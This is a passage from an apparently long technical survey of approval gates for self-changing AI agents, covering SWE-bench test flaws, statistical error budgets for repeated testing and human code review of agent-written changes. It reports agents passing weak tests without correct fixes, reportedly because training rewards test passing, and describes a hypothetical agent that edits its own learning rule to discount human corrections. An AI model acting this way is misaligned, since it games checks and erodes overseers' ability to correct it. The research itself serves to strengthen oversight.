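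Different proposers can also make the same mistake. One SWE-bench task required a change to how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The code must convert a password stored as a number to text, but the original test used only a password that was already text. Yu and colleagues found 25 agent-written solutions that passed without the conversion. If several agents or attempts produce the same solution, that is weak evidence that the solution is right.

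The same paper examines 100 solutions that its stronger tests had rejected. In 47 the logic was wrong, and another 35 solved the main case but missed special cases. The paper suggests that agents write such solutions because training rewards them for passing tests. SWE-bench hides its grading tests while an agent works, so these agents could not revise their code to pass them. If the system proposing a change can read the approval tests, a larger share of wrong changes might pass.

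### Wrong changes that pass

Three studies from 2026 applied a stricter standard to changes that had passed their tests. Yu and colleagues used their stronger tests. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one additional requirement for each task. In March, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited maintainers of the software to review the changes as they would any other.

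| Study | Stricter standard | Test-passing changes that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Stronger tests | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) |
| He and colleagues | A stated requirement with its own test | 221 of 644 (34.3%) |
| METR | A maintainer would merge the change | Roughly half, after an adjustment |

These figures are not false acceptance rates, which would also require a count of the bad changes that the tests stopped.

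With the stronger tests, the top agent's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it moved from first place to fifth. Tests that an earlier project, UTBoost, had added to the benchmark rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 solutions. The number of wrong changes found therefore depends heavily on how thorough the tests are, and 19.8% may still be too low. New tests can also inflate the figure by rejecting correct solutions that differ from the reference. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand, found this problem in 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected those tests before calculating the final figures.

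He and colleagues built their requirements from comments that real reviewers had made on pull requests. In one task, the agent has to make a program report an error when it meets a data type it cannot store, and the additional requirement is that the error message names the type. A repair whose error message omits the type passes the ordinary test but fails the additional one. The rule that the trimming routine must keep the first message is the same kind of requirement.

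Even when the agents in this study were told about the requirement, a third of their otherwise successful repairs broke it. When He and colleagues left it out of the instructions, about half did. Requirements to apply a fix to every similar case, or to clean up resources afterwards, were among the hardest to meet. Models generated the tasks from the review comments, and each agent tried each task only once, so the rates for ordinary work could differ. Automatic tests could check all of these requirements, so an approval step could include them if someone thinks of them first.

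In METR's study, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They could reject it for not solving the problem, breaking other code, or being poorly written. To measure how much their decisions vary, METR also gave them 47 changes by people that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores.

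Disagreement about style explains only part of this gap. Even when METR counted every change that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' rates were about half of their test scores. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, which made acceptance less likely than in ordinary work, but METR also told the reviewers to ignore missing tests, which made it more likely. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR does not claim that agents cannot meet the maintainers' standard.

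Poorly written but working code may matter more in a self-changing agent than elsewhere, because the next version has to read and edit it.

### Correct changes that fail

Tests can also reject working code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. In at least 59.4% of these tasks, faulty tests rejected correct solutions. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the percentage does not apply to the rest of the benchmark. But even if the tests for all the other tasks were sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, had this problem.

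In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 changes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected change in only one task. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but both can be right, because a solution can be wrong even when the task has a faulty test.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, where the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited that benchmark as well, found about 30% of the tasks broken, and withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder, the faults included overly strict tests and vague or misleading task descriptions.

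Dan and colleagues then reviewed all 731 public tasks, and repaired or removed 480 of them. They sorted the tasks by their main defect:

| Main defect | Tasks | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading program or its environment | 247 | Correct solutions fail |
| Tests require something the task never states | 141 | Correct solutions fail |
| Tests leave part of the change unchecked | 34 | Incomplete solutions pass |
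| The task gives away part of the solution | 22 | The task is easier than intended |
| The task contradicts its tests | 15 | Correct solutions fail |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

Of the 480 tasks, 403 had defects that lead to false rejections. Dan and colleagues counted a task as repaired if any of its files had changed, so some of these defects may never have affected a score.

In one task, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the test required the folder name without its ending, such as "Sample" for "Sample.app". The instructions did not mention removing the ending, and no agent had passed. After one sentence in the instructions was corrected to say so, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved the task. In other cases, 44 runs failed because of a fault in the grading program, which could not install the hidden tests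 if the agent had edited one of the same data files. Correct solutions sometimes had to edit those files.

The opposite error occurred in a task about storing data in a cache, which keeps recent results so a program can fetch them quickly. The tests checked only what happens when something goes wrong, so a function that stored nothing and another that never found anything both passed.

When an agent's changes to itself must pass a test, a faulty test can block a good change. The proposer may also build the wrong behaviour into the next version if it keeps revising a change until the test passes.

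### Stricter tests reject more good changes

A suite that catches more wrong changes often rejects more correct ones too. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often tests written by coding agents accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. They collected 82,579 solutions to 619 tasks and ran each agent's tests on all the solutions to the same task. About a third of the solutions were correct, meaning that the benchmark's official tests accepted them. They first removed tasks whose official tests seemed weak or too narrow.

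On average, the tests by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.57% of the wrong solutions, the best result among the 12 agents, but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Those by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 74.12% of the wrong solutions and accepted 76.47% of the correct ones. An approval from GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by at least 4.4 (0.502/0.114), compared with 18 for the example gate in the first section.

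A suite can make both errors on the same task. Caddy, a web server, failed to start if its settings listed several default network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that correctly failed on the faulty version and passed on the reference solution. But it did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a solution they reject. It also required an error message when the list was empty, so it rejected a solution they accept. The bug report does not mention the order or the empty list. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests gave the right result for every solution in only 9.21% of the tasks, and no other agent did better.

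This is a harder problem than most approval steps face, because one suite had to judge more than a hundred solutions per task. But it suggests that an approval step should try new tests on several correct and several wrong changes before relying on them, rather than only checking that they fail on the old code and pass on one good solution.

### What it costs to repair a suite

Generating additional tests is cheap, but deciding whether a test is right takes people a lot of time. Yu and colleagues spent an average of $4.98 for each task in which their new tests exposed a wrong solution. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, two automated audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours, about two hours per task, judging whether the flags were correct.

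The engineers kept 43 of these tasks unchanged, repaired 68 and discarded 89. If a test checked something that the instructions left out, they could add it to the instructions, but they never changed a test to match the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the revised instructions. The repaired task went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

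In one of the two audits, a model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. In the other, four agents attempted every task, and a model judged whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. The second audit flagged 39 tasks that the first had missed. Dan and colleagues conclude that a faulty test can go unnoticed until an agent is good enough to write a sensible solution that the test wrongly rejects. A suite that worked well for a weaker proposer may therefore need another review when the proposer improves.

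## Repeated testing and the build-up of false acceptances

The 3/n limit in the previous section applies to a single candidate that is finished before anyone draws the tests. A self-changing agent submits many candidates to the same gate, which weakens the gate in two ways. Chance errors add up, so even a gate with a low false acceptance rate will probably let a bad change through eventually. The proposer also learns from earlier verdicts, so its later candidates increasingly fit the gate's tests. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) describes three common ways of choosing which versions of a harness to keep, and notes that all of them can overfit because they select on measured scores.

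### How verdicts reveal the tests

Suppose a gate keeps its tests hidden and answers only accept or reject. If 100 candidates are fixed in advance, there are 100 chances of a false acceptance. If the proposer instead chooses each candidate based on the earlier verdicts, there are two possible second candidates, four possible third ones, and $2^{100}-1$ possible candidates over 100 rounds. The tests influence which of these the proposer submits, so a safe estimate of the risk of a false acceptance has to cover all of them.

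Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turn this counting argument into a general rule: the fewer bits a proposer learns about held-out tests, the longer those tests remain reliable. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a number of tests $n$ that is large enough. For $N$ possible candidates with scores between 0 and 1,

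$$n = \frac{\ln(2N/\beta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

tests keep every measured score within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, with probability at least $1-\beta$. For scores within 5 percentage points and 95% probability, this gives:

| Situation | Possible candidates | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 1 | 740 |
| 100 candidates fixed in advance | 100 | 1,660 |
| 100 rounds, with new tests after the fifth acceptance | about 79 million | 4,380 |
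| 100 rounds, reacting to every verdict | about $2^{100}$ | 14,600 |

The third row uses the idea behind SparseValidate, one of the two algorithms that Dwork and colleagues propose. When nearly all the answers are the same, the record of them is short and reveals little. A gate that reports exact scores reveals much more than one bit per round, so its tests become unreliable after fewer rounds.

Their other algorithm, Thresholdout, suits a proposer that has visible tests of its own. It compares the candidate's average score on the visible tests with its average on the hidden ones. If the two are close, the proposer learns only that they are close. Otherwise, it receives a figure with random noise added, so that no answer depends much on any single hidden test. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden tests, as long as the number of overfitted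 candidates grows no faster than the square of the number of hidden tests. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions a related method by Blum and Hardt for keeping machine-learning competition leaderboards accurate.

### An error budget for the whole run

An approval step can avoid reusing tests by drawing fresh ones for every candidate. Chance errors still add up, but a fixed allowance can limit their total. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof of improvement with a statistical test and divides such an allowance among all the tests the system will ever run.

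Let $s_k$ be the incumbent at attempt $k$, $c_k$ the candidate, and $U$ the true average score on a chosen distribution of tasks. The test tries to rule out the null hypothesis that the candidate is no better:

$$H_k:\; U(c_k) - U(s_k) \le 0.$$

If $H_k$ is true, the chance of acceptance must be at most $\alpha_k$. One suitable schedule is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \alpha_k = \delta \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right) = \delta.$$

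With a total budget $\delta$ of 5%, the first three attempts get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. An attempt goes as follows:

1. The proposer drafts candidates and may screen them on development data.
2. The system freezes one candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It records the attempt and sets $\alpha_k$ aside before it sees any result.
4. It runs both versions on freshly drawn tasks and accepts the candidate only if the test passes at level $\alpha_k$.
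5. It counts the allowance as spent, even if the attempt failed or crashed.

The theorem says that the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most $\delta$. The proof is short. Let $A_k$ be the event that the gate accepts at attempt $k$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

$$P\Big(\bigcup_k (H_k \cap A_k)\Big) \;\le\; \sum_k P(H_k \cap A_k) \;\le\; \sum_k \alpha_k \;\le\; \delta.$$

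The second step requires each test to be valid given everything that happened before it. Drawing fresh tasks after the freeze can ensure this. The attempts need not be independent, so the proposer may learn from every earlier result. A restart must not reset $k$, and no candidate may alter the scoring or the budget records.

In their simulations, Wu and colleagues use a test whose results can be checked before all the data are in. The test is like a series of bets by a gambler who starts with \$1 and stakes a fixed fraction of the money on the candidate in every paired comparison. If the fraction is one half, the money grows by half when only the candidate succeeds, halves when only the incumbent does, and otherwise stays the same. If the candidate is no better, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ dollars is at most $\alpha_k$. This target is \$40 at attempt 1, which takes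 ten straight wins, and \$2,200 at attempt 10, which takes nineteen.

### Results from simulated runs

Wu and colleagues chose a problem small enough that they could compute every true score and so count errors exactly. The program calculates integrals by splitting an interval into pieces, and each change raises or lowers the number of pieces, which stays between 8 and 64. The score is the share of 36 integrals that the program calculates to within a given tolerance. They simulated 2,000 runs for each of two tolerances. Every run started from 16 pieces and lasted 40 rounds.

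Every candidate first had to beat the incumbent on eight sampled tasks. One gate accepted any candidate that did. Two others then collected up to 1,024 more pairs. One of these allowed a 5% chance of false acceptance on each attempt, while the other limited the chance of any false acceptance to 5% over the whole run.

| Tolerance | Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Average final score | Pairs per run |
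|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 5% per attempt | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 5% for the whole run | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| $10^{-3}$ | Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| $10^{-4}$ | Screening only | 0% | 60.96% | 320 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 5% per attempt | 0% | 60.96% | 859 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 5% for the whole run | 0% | 60.96% | 1,021 |
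| $10^{-4}$ | Reject everything | 0% | 33.33% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, every run with a false acceptance included a change that lowered the score. The whole-run budget made no false acceptances in 2,000 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.19%. It also raised the final score by almost two points, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. At the stricter tolerance, screening alone made no errors and reached the same score with the fewest comparisons. The results support collecting fresh evidence before accepting a change, but they are no reason to prefer the whole-run budget to a plain 5% limit per attempt.

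The two rules did differ in four further simulations with artificial gains and losses. Under the whole-run budget, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs had a false acceptance, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% under the rule allowing 5% per attempt. Nearly all the additional errors were changes with no effect, which the theorem counts as false acceptances. The budget also blocked real improvements. In one of the settings with small gains, it accepted an average of 0.32 improvements per run, compared with 1.30 under the other rule.

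*PACE* (2026) favours a fixed error level for each decision because a correction across rounds was so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement. However, PACE does not bound the chance of an error somewhere in the run. An error budget for the whole run therefore makes most sense where a single wrong change could do serious damage.

Wu and colleagues also tested two candidate versions of a real image classifier, with 25,000 paired comparisons each. The first candidate was right on 3,941 images that the incumbent got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the incumbent got right, so the gate accepted it. The second had scored 0.43 points higher than its parent on development data, but selection on that data had probably exaggerated its gain. In the fresh comparison, it alone was right on 401 images and it alone was wrong on 405, so the gate rejected it. Both samples came from one fixed pool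 of images, so the guarantee covers accuracy only on that pool.

### What the evidence costs

For a simple test with a fixed sample size, Wu and colleagues give a number of paired observations that is enough to detect a true gain $\mu$ with probability $1-\beta$:

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the budget is 5%, the true gain is 0.02 (two percentage points) and the chance of detecting it is 80%. At attempt 1, $\alpha_1 = 0.025$, so the squared bracket is about 10.2, and multiplying by $2/0.02^2 = 5{,}000$ gives about 51,000 pairs. The requirement rises to about 82,000 pairs at attempt 10, where $\alpha_{10}$ is about 0.00045, and to about 113,000 at attempt 100.

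The shrinking allowance thus accounts for a modest part of the number of pairs needed. The size of the gain matters far more, because halving it quadruples the number of pairs. Detecting a gain of ten points would take only about 2,000 pairs at attempt 1. Other tests can need fewer observations, especially if the two versions usually give the same result. But SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and running them repeatedly would only establish that the candidate is better on those 500.

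If the sample size cannot grow, the gate gradually stops accepting anything. In the artificial simulations, with at most 512 win-or-lose comparisons, the betting test accepts 28.7% of candidates with a gain of 0.10 at a level of 5%, but only 4.6% at the level the budget allows for attempt 10. No other test could accept more than 14.6% at that level. Wu and colleagues prove that such a cap makes the total number of acceptances finite, however long the system runs.

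Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, measured how many good changes a cautious gate rejects. Their agent produced 288 changes to its harness for data-science programming problems. The gate, which used 48 validation tasks for each of four settings, approved two. They then ran the existing harness and every valid changed version three times on separate audit tasks. Depending on how the agent had generated the changes, 26% to 39% appeared to meet the target, but these shares are very uncertain. For one rejected change, the gate's estimate of the contribution was 14.6 points, but the lower confidence bound was only 3.8, below the required 5. More runs confirmed that this change raised the overall score on the audit tasks by at least 5.6 points.

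Their gate requires a minimum gain on tasks the incumbent fails and limits the change on tasks it solves. It approves a candidate only if the gain outweighs the largest loss the limit allows plus measurement error. As with Wu and colleagues' budget, the error allowances for all the rounds add up to a limit for the run. The rule also puts a ceiling on how far the agent can improve. Suppose every task is either solved or failed, the limit on change is 5 points, and measurement error could total 2 points. Once the agent solves about 93% of its tasks, too few failures remain for any gain to outweigh the possible loss and measurement error, so the gate can't approve any more changes. Measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst raises the ceiling, but Cai and colleagues prove that the amount of checking needed in the worst case still grows at least in inverse proportion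 to the room left for improvement.

### Small permitted losses

Some gates accept a candidate slightly worse than the incumbent because it is cheaper or simpler, or because a strict improvement is too hard to demonstrate. Suppose a diagnostic program is 90% accurate and each update may lose up to one percentage point against the version it replaces. After 20 updates that each lose a full point, accuracy is 70%. An error budget doesn't prevent this, because all 20 updates satisfied the gate's rule.

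*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) studies this problem, called bio-creep, in medical software that changes after approval. In the paper's simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies without an error guarantee. Two policies that limited the rate of bad approvals controlled it, and still approved most of the beneficial updates they would have approved without that limit.

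Choosing the right comparison is part of the remedy. If every update must also stay within one point of the original version, the total loss cannot exceed one point after any number of updates. To protect later gains as well, the gate must compare each candidate with the best version approved so far. A guarantee based on Gao and colleagues' definition of a bad change would also let small losses accumulate, because the definition excludes losses below the chosen margin.

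Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a gate that takes its shrinking error allowances from the Statistical Gödel Machine but tolerates a small loss. It runs the current version and the candidate on the same tasks, calculates a lower bound on the gain, and accepts the candidate if the bound is no lower than minus the tolerance. Before deciding, it subtracts a correction because an accepted edit changes the agent's future tasks and data. Sengupta leaves open whether the combined method is safe when the agent writes the proposals. The live tests on SWE-bench left out the gate because it took too long to run, so their results provide no evidence about it.

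### Why the set of possible versions needs a limit

Instead of drawing fresh tests, a gate can reuse one validation set if it limits in advance what the system can become. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, propose a Two-Gate rule of this kind. (Cai and colleagues use the same name for their own, different rule.) A candidate must satisfy two conditions:

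- Its measured error on the validation set is lower than the incumbent's by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$.
- It belongs to a family of possible versions, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most $K$.

Capacity here means VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. If it is at most $K$, a large enough validation set measures the error of every member of the family to within $\varepsilon_V$ at once. The measured errors of the current and changed versions may each be off by $\varepsilon_V$, so a measured improvement of $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$ guarantees a true improvement of at least $\tau$. Because every accepted change must lower the true error by at least $\tau$, the gate can accept only a limited number of changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best version in the family has 10%, and $\tau$ is two points, at most ten changes can pass.

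Without the second condition, an agent can keep improving its test scores while losing its ability to learn. In Wang and colleagues' example, a program sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that helps. A higher degree never worsens the best fit to existing data, so each step can look justified. But with 100 examples, polynomials of degree 99 can reproduce any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the program will classify new numbers correctly. A validation gain shows only that one version did better on one sample, not that the data can still single out a good version from everything the agent can now become. Wang and colleagues prove that learning from enough data remains guaranteed in general if and only if the whole set of reachable versions has finite capacity.

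The limit is hard to apply to an agent that edits code. A cap of 1,000 bytes on the edited part leaves about $2^{8000}$ possible versions. By the earlier formula, measuring all of them to within five points would take about 1.1 million tests. Real agents reach only a small fraction of these versions, but the theorem assumes a proven bound on what they can reach.

### Wrong scores, changed conditions and unmeasured harm

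These guarantees all concern the average of a chosen score on a chosen distribution of tasks. If the airline agent's score counts completed cancellations but not whether the customer agreed to them, a gate with a 5% budget can reliably select versions that cancel more bookings without asking. Wu and colleagues say that accounting for errors cannot repair a badly chosen objective. A guarantee about the average also does not limit rare disasters. A change that helps slightly on almost every task but destroys a user's files on one in 100,000 can still raise the true average score.

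Conditions can also change after approval. If all the test conversations fit within the length limit, the faulty trimming routine differs only in being faster, and the gate is right by its own standard to accept it. The instructions start to disappear when users hold longer conversations. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods against bio-creep control errors only if the data keep coming from the same distribution, and looks for approval rules that work when the distribution changes. Starting a new budget for each period doesn't solve the problem, because the tests in each period still have to represent the tasks that follow. Cai and colleagues subtract the total drift from the guaranteed improvement, which requires a limit on how far conditions have moved.

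Some harms appear only when somebody tries to correct the system. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), Wang, Dorchen and Jin describe an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections. It repeatedly edits its own learning rule to reduce the weight of the corrections but not of the rewards. Its task score can stay the same or rise, so a gate that tests only that score can let every edit through. A test for this harm would have to give the candidate a correction and measure how much its later behaviour changes.

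## Human review as the approval step

Proof checkers and test suites apply a requirement that somebody has already written down. A human reviewer can also question the requirement.

A reviewer can object that nobody needs the change, that its tests check the wrong thing, or that the next person to edit the code won't understand it. For the airline agent's new instruction, "confirm before any cancellation", a test can show that the agent now asks before it cancels. A reviewer might ask whether a customer who has just written "yes, I'm sure" should have to confirm again, or whether the rule belongs in the code that performs cancellations, where the model could not ignore it.

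*Who Approved This?* (2026) describes how engineers review changes at a financial software startup where agents write much of the code. One engineer checks the tests the agent wrote and looks for needless complexity. Another approved two agent-built changes on condition that a separate fix deal with a figure that would otherwise pass as valid.

### Reviewing the trimming change

The pull request for the faster trimming routine might contain the following diff, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one:

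```diff
 def trim(m, limit):
-    m = list(m)
-    while total_size(m) > limit:
-        del m[1]
-    return m
+    total, k = 0, len(m)
+    while k > 0 and total + m[k-1].size <= limit:
+        total += m[k-1].size
+        k -= 1
+    return m[k:]
```

The old rule appears only in the index of `del m[1]`. Python counts from zero, so the old code deletes the second message and always keeps the first. To see the problem, a reviewer has to notice the 1 and wonder why it isn't a 0. The reason is that another part of the harness puts the user's standing instructions in the first message, but that code didn't change, so it isn't in the diff. The reviewer also has to think of a conversation longer than the limit, because the two versions behave identically on shorter ones.

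A reviewer who knows the harness might see this within seconds, but a careful reviewer who doesn't could check every added line, confirm that the output always fits, see that the tests pass, and approve the change.

A reviewer who thinks about the routine's purpose might also notice that both versions drop instructions the user gives later in the conversation. The reviewer could ask the agent to mark instructions explicitly so that the routine no longer relies on their position.

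### How many faults people find

In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM described a very thorough form of review called inspection. Four people, usually a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester, study the code separately and then meet. One of them paraphrases it piece by piece while the others look for errors. In a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements, and later testing found another 8, so the inspections found 82% of the known errors. Fagan suggested covering about 150 lines of code an hour in the meeting.

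Most teams now use a lighter process in which one colleague reads the diff alone. Jason Cohen's 2006 study of a Cisco team covered 2,500 such reviews by 50 developers over ten months. When reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Cohen recommended reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. His company sold the review software the team used. The reviewers also chose their own speed, so some of the fast reviews may have covered simple code with few defects to find.

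Neither study could measure what share of all the faults the reviewers caught. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) could, because they knew of seven security vulnerabilities in a small web application. They hired 30 freelance developers to review it by hand. On average, the developers found 2.33 of the seven, or a third. None found all seven, about a fifth found none, and more experienced developers did not reliably do better. If every reviewer independently had a one-in-three chance of spotting a given vulnerability, it would take eight reviewers to reach a 95% chance that at least one would spot it. Real reviewers tend to miss the same hard cases, so even eight might not be enough.

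Most controlled experiments with model-written code have not measured how well reviewers detect faults. Al Madi (2022) tracked the eyes of 21 programmers and found that they looked less at code from GitHub Copilot than at code from a human partner, although the two were about equally readable. In a study of 47 people doing security-related tasks, Perry and colleagues (2023) found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. Sandoval and colleagues (2023) found little difference in a similar experiment with 58 people working in C. These three studies used models that are now several generations old, and participants in the last two were judging code they had helped to write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on maintainability by Borg and colleagues,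 in which developers who later extended AI-assisted code found it no more difficult to work with than other code.

### When more changes arrive than people can read

A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with unlimited use of AI coding tools. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

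| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The first row is a 2.09-fold increase, based on the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. When He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month, they could attribute about a 1.46-fold increase to AI use.

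The total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. If the volume and review coverage figures share a starting point, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

Scrutiny fell for human-written and AI-written changes alike. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. This suggests that scrutiny fell because reviewers were short of time, not because they were more lenient towards AI.

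Merge and revert rates barely moved after the change. The merge rate gradually fell by six points, and the share of pull requests that undo earlier ones fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a merge rate can also stay high because reviewers have become more lenient. The revert rate counts only faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the pull request, so it misses code that works but is hard to maintain.

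Review time can be roughly estimated from reading speed. The median pull request at this company grew from 35 to 61 lines, so a developer who submitted 44.3 pull requests of that size a month would produce about 2,700 lines. One colleague reading 400 lines an hour would need nearly seven hours to review them. Four people working at Fagan's pace would spend 72 person-hours in meetings, not counting preparation. For the earlier period, the same estimates are under two hours for one colleague and about 20 person-hours for four people.

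Chen and Stratton found a different response in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. The November 2026 version, as summarised by Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. It compares firms before and after they adopted coding agents, using differences in when they adopted them. Pull requests rose by 35.7%, while completed tasks rose by 13.7%, a borderline result. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, reviews took 58.5% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

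According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, an earlier version of the paper found that the share of pull requests where reviewers required changes nearly doubled. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the same version found average review time rose from 7.03 days to 10.48. Woodruff had written days earlier that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it without reading it. He withdrew the claim after seeing these results, but noted that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be unusually disciplined and that bug reports are a poor measure of outages.

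The two studies are compatible if reviewers' response depends on how much extra code arrives. In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, code volume rose by about a third, coding work fell by an estimated 22.7% and review work rose by 43.4%. The company that He and colleagues studied had three times as much code to review and a public target for merged changes. Its reviewers could not have matched that increase without doing far less of their other work.

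Evidence from elsewhere is similarly mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for those with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor. The paper também classifies the contributors with the strongest signs of automation as fleet operators. Their review rate was already only about 50% before coding agents came into use, and it then dropped below 30%, or to 40% in repositories active throughout the period.

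*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review, and that pull requests from people who did not own the code were approved especially quickly. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones but merged faster.

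### Fatigue, trust or better code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how individual reviewers change with experience, using 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in open-source projects during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the average number of line-specific comments fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

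An approval rate depends on both the reviewers and the code. With $g$, $a$ and $r$ again standing for the share of good proposals and the false acceptance and false rejection rates,

$$\text{approval rate} = g(1-r) + (1-g)a.$$

Suppose reviewers start with $a = 5\%$ and $r = 10\%$, and count any review that does not approve as a rejection. An approval rate of 30.1% then means that 29.5% of the proposals are good. Two different changes could raise the approval rate to 36.8%:

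| | Good proposals | False acceptance rate | Bad changes among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 29.5% | 5% | 12% |
| The code improves | 37.4% | 5% | 9% |
| The reviewers become careless | 29.5% | 14.5% | 28% |

Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they looked for indirect evidence. Agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, which counts against the idea that later ones were easier. A reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did. If better models were the main reason approvals rose, the date should have mattered more. Reviewers also didn't become more lenient in general. In January 2025, they approved 30.7% of agent-written pull requests and 37.8% of human-written ones in the same projects. By June, they approved the agents' work about 10 points more often than people's.

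Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the best explanation. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also had the largest drop in comments, and the authors argue that reviewers who had come to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely. This argument is weak because a comment usually records an objection, so better code would draw fewer comments even from someone who reads every line. The code can also improve with experience if reviewers who assign tasks to an agent learn which ones it handles well.

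The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which is consistent with a longer queue but does not show how long anyone spent reading. A better test would be to insert known faults into some changes and measure how often reviewers catch them as they gain experience. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers their own approval trend alongside later defect data, and rotating reviewers so that no one handles too many agent-written changes.

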